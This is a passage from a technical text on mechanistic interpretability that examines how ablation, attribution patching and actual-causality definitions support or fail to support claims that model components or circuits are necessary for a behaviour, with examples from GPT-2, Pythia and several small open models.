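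*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes circuits much more repeatable by running the search on many randomly reduced datasets and keeping a component only if it appears often enough. Across 40 random seeds on 100 classes of images, the average overlap was 0.973. But a repeatable result can still be wrong, as when attribution patching gives both components of the redundant pair a score of 0 every time.

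### Natural states and actual removals

A gradient taken in the intact run has a clear advantage over every ablation because it never puts the network in an unnatural state. The replacement value a′ is used only in a multiplication after the run, so it never passes through later layers. Consider a smooth version of the earlier network in which a and b always agree, y = b + 3(a − b)². When both are 1, the gradient scores are 0 for a and 1 for b, which correctly shows that the output comes from b. Setting a to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. Integrated gradients lack this advantage because the intermediate points on their path are blends that no text produces.

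In the same network, the gradient score of 0 does not predict the effect of deleting a. The slope at full strength also does not show whether a backup switches on or a plateau ends further along the response curve.

Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a filter. Researchers score every component by gradient, then patch the highest-ranked ones. Patching reveals which of these scores were too high, but it can miss important components that scored near zero, because those are not patched individually. To check for such omissions, researchers patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. If the components' effects roughly add up, this comparison gives a statistical upper bound on the size of a missed effect.

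## From a measured effect to a claim of necessity

An ablation effect or a gradient score measures how much a specific change to a component moves a specific output on specific inputs. Calling the component necessary for a behaviour goes further. Researchers use "necessary" for several different claims, and the same measurement can support one and refute another.

### Readings of "necessary"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, requires only that removing or zeroing the component reliably damages the behaviour. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 70% would satisfy the second definition but not the first.

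Claims of necessity also differ in what they assume about the rest of the network, as two small networks illustrate. The first is the earlier network with a full backup, y = a + s, where s supplies the missing 1 − a once a falls below 0.5. The second is a chain in which c copies a, and y = c. As before, a and b are 1 in the normal run. In this example, the behaviour fails when y falls to 0, and a set of components is called fatal if removing all of them makes the behaviour fail but removing only some of them does not.

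| Network | Is a necessary if everything else stays fixed? | Is a necessary if later components can respond? | Fatal set containing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole route | Yes | Yes | a |
| Redundant pair | No | No | a and b |
| Joint requirement | Yes | Yes | a |
| Full backup | Yes | No | a and s |
| Chain | No | Yes | a |

Measuring direct effects answers the question in the second column, and measuring total effects answers the one in the third. In the full backup, a supplies the entire output, but the network does equally well without it. In the chain, a has no direct effect, but the network produces no output without it.

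A component that isn't necessary on its own can still be necessary in a weaker sense if it belongs to a fatal set, a group of components whose joint removal makes the model fail. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give an example from GPT-2 on the IOI task. They tested three connections that form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one connection, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two.

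A component can also be necessary on every input or only on average. If removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, it may be indispensable on a tenth of the prompts and irrelevant on the rest. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the claim that the output on a specific input would have been different without the component. They point out that this requires specifying what stays fixed. Once researchers have done so, they can check the claim prompt by prompt by running the network on the same prompt again with the component removed.

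The strongest reading of a necessity claim covers every network that does the task, and ablating one model can't establish that. GPT-2 small and similar models trained with different random seeds differ in how many heads carry the IOI answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one interpretation can have many implementations, each a different circuit. These networks may therefore all need the same algorithmic step, even if different components carry it out.

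### The argument from a drop to necessity

The usual argument for necessity has five premises:

1. The behaviour dropped when the researcher intervened.
2. The drop came from losing the component, not from what replaced it.
3. The rest of the network worked as usual.
4. No other route could have supplied the behaviour.
5. The tested inputs cover the claim.

An ablation directly measures the drop in performance, whereas a gradient only predicts it. Removing any sizeable part of a network tends to do some harm, so researchers usually compare the drop with the effect of removing the same number of random components of the same kind.

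Comparing the selected neurons with random ones doesn't test whether the replacement value caused the damage. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had no noticeable effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model's confidence depends on these neurons being active, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

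An intervention may also fail to remove the variable that the claim is about. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from a layer's activity, and then delete the direction it uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each deletion and found that the new probe matched the original's accuracy. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still predict the depth perfectly.

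Jiang explains this with a state that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If later layers read only the first copy, deleting it ruins the output even though the second copy still holds the information. The damage can show that the model depends on the deleted direction, but not that it depends on the information. To test for that, Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were deleted. This is much better evidence of necessity, though it doesn't cover information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

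It is harder to establish whether the rest of the network worked as usual. If later components are held fixed, their outputs still reflect the component that was removed. If they are allowed to respond, they may receive input that never occurs naturally. A component that normally opposes the ablated one and does so less after the ablation is still following its normal rule, but a previously inactive pathway that switches on violates the assumption that the rest of the network worked as usual. Clamping tests and disturbances of matching size can help detect such violations. A gradient taken in the intact run avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the component.

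The premise about other routes can mean simply that deleting the component would end the behaviour. The total effect is enough to test this, because any route that took over would limit the drop in performance. The premise can also mean that the network contains no other way to do the task. This claim is much stronger, because it requires the component to belong to every set of components that can produce the behaviour.

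Chen and colleagues tested this stronger claim by searching repeatedly for IOI circuits, with a penalty for reusing connections. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289 that shared only 96. Each gave 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. Yet removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, along with some 30,000 others, and the model still failed. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the removed circuit was the only one that could do the task. But even if another circuit works in isolation, the damaged model may not be able to use it.

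The path through head 10.7 gives some reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several mechanisms are active during normal operation. The path answers 86.7% of IOI sentences correctly by itself, but head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the correct name's logit in the intact model. In isolation, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once, which favours the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the isolated path reaches the right answer in a way that the intact model does not.

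Results about alternative sets of neurons also need careful interpretation. In another experiment, Yavuz gave three models two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the correct answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone (here, naming the main character) and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Neither subset is therefore necessary for producing the wrong answer, but the two are not redundant for the right answer, because altering either one is enough to lose it.

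The last premise fails if the model produces the behaviour differently on inputs outside the test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on variants of the same task. In 86 of 136 pairs, a circuit transferred in only one direction. Chen and colleagues found a similar result on IOI. When they excluded the three connections through head 10.7, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits when it handled the two name orders separately. The connections seem indispensable only if one circuit has to handle both orders.

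Papers often leave such limits out. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. A common example was calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit". They judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the count doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

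### From no drop to no role

Removing a component can change nothing even if the component plays a role, because redundant components can make up for its loss. Researchers sometimes overlook this and conclude from the lack of an effect that the component plays no role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that damage after an intervention may reveal a component's role even if the absence of damage doesn't rule one out.

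The argument also fails if the intervention removed too little. In a pretrained Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, while deleting the larger subspace eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Jiang found that the probe's direction carried no more of the layer's variation than a random direction, so deleting it was a very weak test.

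When a network chooses between answers, ablating a component that contributes to the choice can leave the answer unchanged even if no other component compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases with two or more components where patching any one changes the decision but ablating any one doesn't. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" if a + b is above 0.5, and both components are 1 for "yes" inputs and −1 for "no" inputs. On a "yes" input, ablating a by setting it to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the answer is still "yes". Patching a with its "no" value of −1 gives a sum of 0, so the answer becomes "no". The ablation result looks like compensation, although b stays at 1 in both cases.

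A final output may also depend on an intermediate step, and that step on a component, without the output depending on the component. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

Mueller found a practical case in Pythia-70M, in a feature that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier search had kept only components that affected the model's final output, and had found nothing feeding into this feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a sequence of earlier features, first for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. Measuring effects only on the final output would have missed how the model recognises such lists.

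### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers have long studied events that seem to be causes even though the effect would have happened without them. The but-for test counts C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match when one match is enough to start the fire. Neither match passes the but-for test, but each is a cause of the fire.

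This is overdetermination, and the redundant pair has the same structure. In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents another from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Suzy's throw also fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The full backup network is a simple case of preemption, since s supplies the output only when a is gone.

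Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causes in a way that covers both situations. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate an early version of the definition. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome if

1. X = x and the outcome both happened;
2. there is a contingency, a setting of some other variables, under which changing X prevents the outcome but leaving X at x does not;
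3. no smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

The second condition also requires that the outcome still occur when we return the variables on the path from X to their actual values. This prevents Billy's throw from counting as a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Billy does. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we restore that fact, the bottle doesn't break.

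Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a causal model. If the model records only who threw a rock and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes, because it doesn't record whose rock hit. The choice to divide a neural network's layer into heads, neurons or directions can therefore change which parts count as causes.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern introduced a later version that lets researchers hold other variables only at their actual values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses this version to explain neural network predictions. In the full backup, a is a cause because the output depends on a when s is held at 0, its value in the intact run. In the redundant pair, changing a does not change the output when b is held at 1, so only a and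 b together count as a cause.

Chockler and Halpern turn the original definition into a number. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

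| Network | Is a a but-for cause? | Responsibility of a | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole route | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant pair | No | ½ | ½ |
| Joint requirement | Yes | 1 | ½ |
| Full backup | No | 1 or ½ | ½ |

Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the redundant pair from the joint requirement. Each of the three connections that Chen and colleagues removed would also score ½, because the behaviour depends on it once one of the others is gone. A group can be necessary even when each component in it has a low score. If 1,000 components supply a signal and any 100 are enough, each has a responsibility of only 1/901, but removing all of them destroys the output.

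With a full backup, a has two possible scores because s is already 0 in the intact run. It scores 1 if we simply hold s there, since no variable has changed, and ½ if we count disabling the backup as a change. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy ½, the score we get by stopping Billy's throw. They also let us exclude unreasonable contingencies, such as one where Billy throws accurately but the rock doesn't hit. In a neural network, we would similarly have to decide whether an off-distribution state is an acceptable contingency.

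According to *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), philosophers broadly agree that no single definition of causation gives the right verdict for all the standard examples. Researchers who call a component a cause should therefore state what they changed and what they held fixed.

Mueller argues that counterfactual tests are still the most practical option for neural networks, because researchers can control every internal value. To miss fewer redundant causes, Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if ablating it harms the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

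In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Many components may instead contribute additively, in which case ablating each one would have a measurable effect. The three connections in GPT-2 look like a possible example of overdetermination, but Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy. Removing one connection could lower the logit difference without changing which name has the higher logit, so these results can't distinguish redundancy from additive contributions that together exceed what the correct answer requires.

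### Testing whole circuits

Testing an entire circuit avoids some of the problems with single components, because redundant members can be removed together. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for six published circuits. Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence tests whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on an example.
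- Independence tests whether, after the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score is unrelated to the intact model's score.
- Minimality tests whether removing each connection matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Of these tests, independence is the closest to strict necessity. A remaining model can perform badly on average and still fail this test if it does better on the examples the intact model finds easy than on the others.

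| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from known code | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test only means the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real problem. The failures on the minimality test are informative, however. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the greater-than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. A circuit can therefore matter as a whole even if many of its connections aren't needed.

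They also tested partial necessity, which requires that removing the circuit does more damage than removing most random circuits of the same size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit under test, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

On the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing every connection did less damage than removing only the circuit when replacement values came from sentences with key words changed, but not with zero ablation. This result matches the later finding that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage on IOI than ablating 26 of them. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

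### Circuits that matter for every task

Even a circuit that passes a necessity test may not explain the behaviour. In May 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and difficult science exam questions. It covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

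For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study used EAP-IG or relevance patching to select the top 10% of units. A task's circuit contained the units selected in at least half of the examples. The study then removed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control contained the same number and types of units, drawn from outside the circuit. The study also measured a specificity gap, the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus its average loss when another task's circuit is removed. The table gives averages over all tasks and models.

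| Units and method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

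Under EAP-IG, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers did much more damage than removing the control. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, because the circuits overlapped heavily. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, but the neurons selected varied widely between examples of the same task. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for an individual example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Mean ablation gave similar results, so the contrast doesn't depend on replacing activations with zero.

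The size of the necessity scores is less certain for the Gemma models. Their EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, and the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. The control is supposed to contain 24 MLP layers too, but only two are left outside the circuit, so the comparison can't fully account for the harm from removing so many layers.

A circuit whose removal harms many unrelated tasks may still be necessary for each of them, but we learn little from the damage about how the model does any particular one. Suppose one component converts text into a form that every later calculation uses, and another adds numbers. Removing either would destroy the model's ability to add, so we can't distinguish them by testing addition alone. We also need to test unrelated tasks, which should all get worse only when we remove the general-purpose component.

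The 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B fit the description of general-purpose components. Fourteen are MLP layers and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token.

A circuit can have a small specificity gap and still contain components specific to its task. Suppose two tasks have outputs y₁ = ct₁ and y₂ = ct₂, where c is common to both. Removing either task's circuit removes c and destroys both outputs, so the gap is zero even though t₁ matters only for the first task. The study therefore also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in the other's, using stricter circuits whose components appeared in every example. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average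 of 25%.
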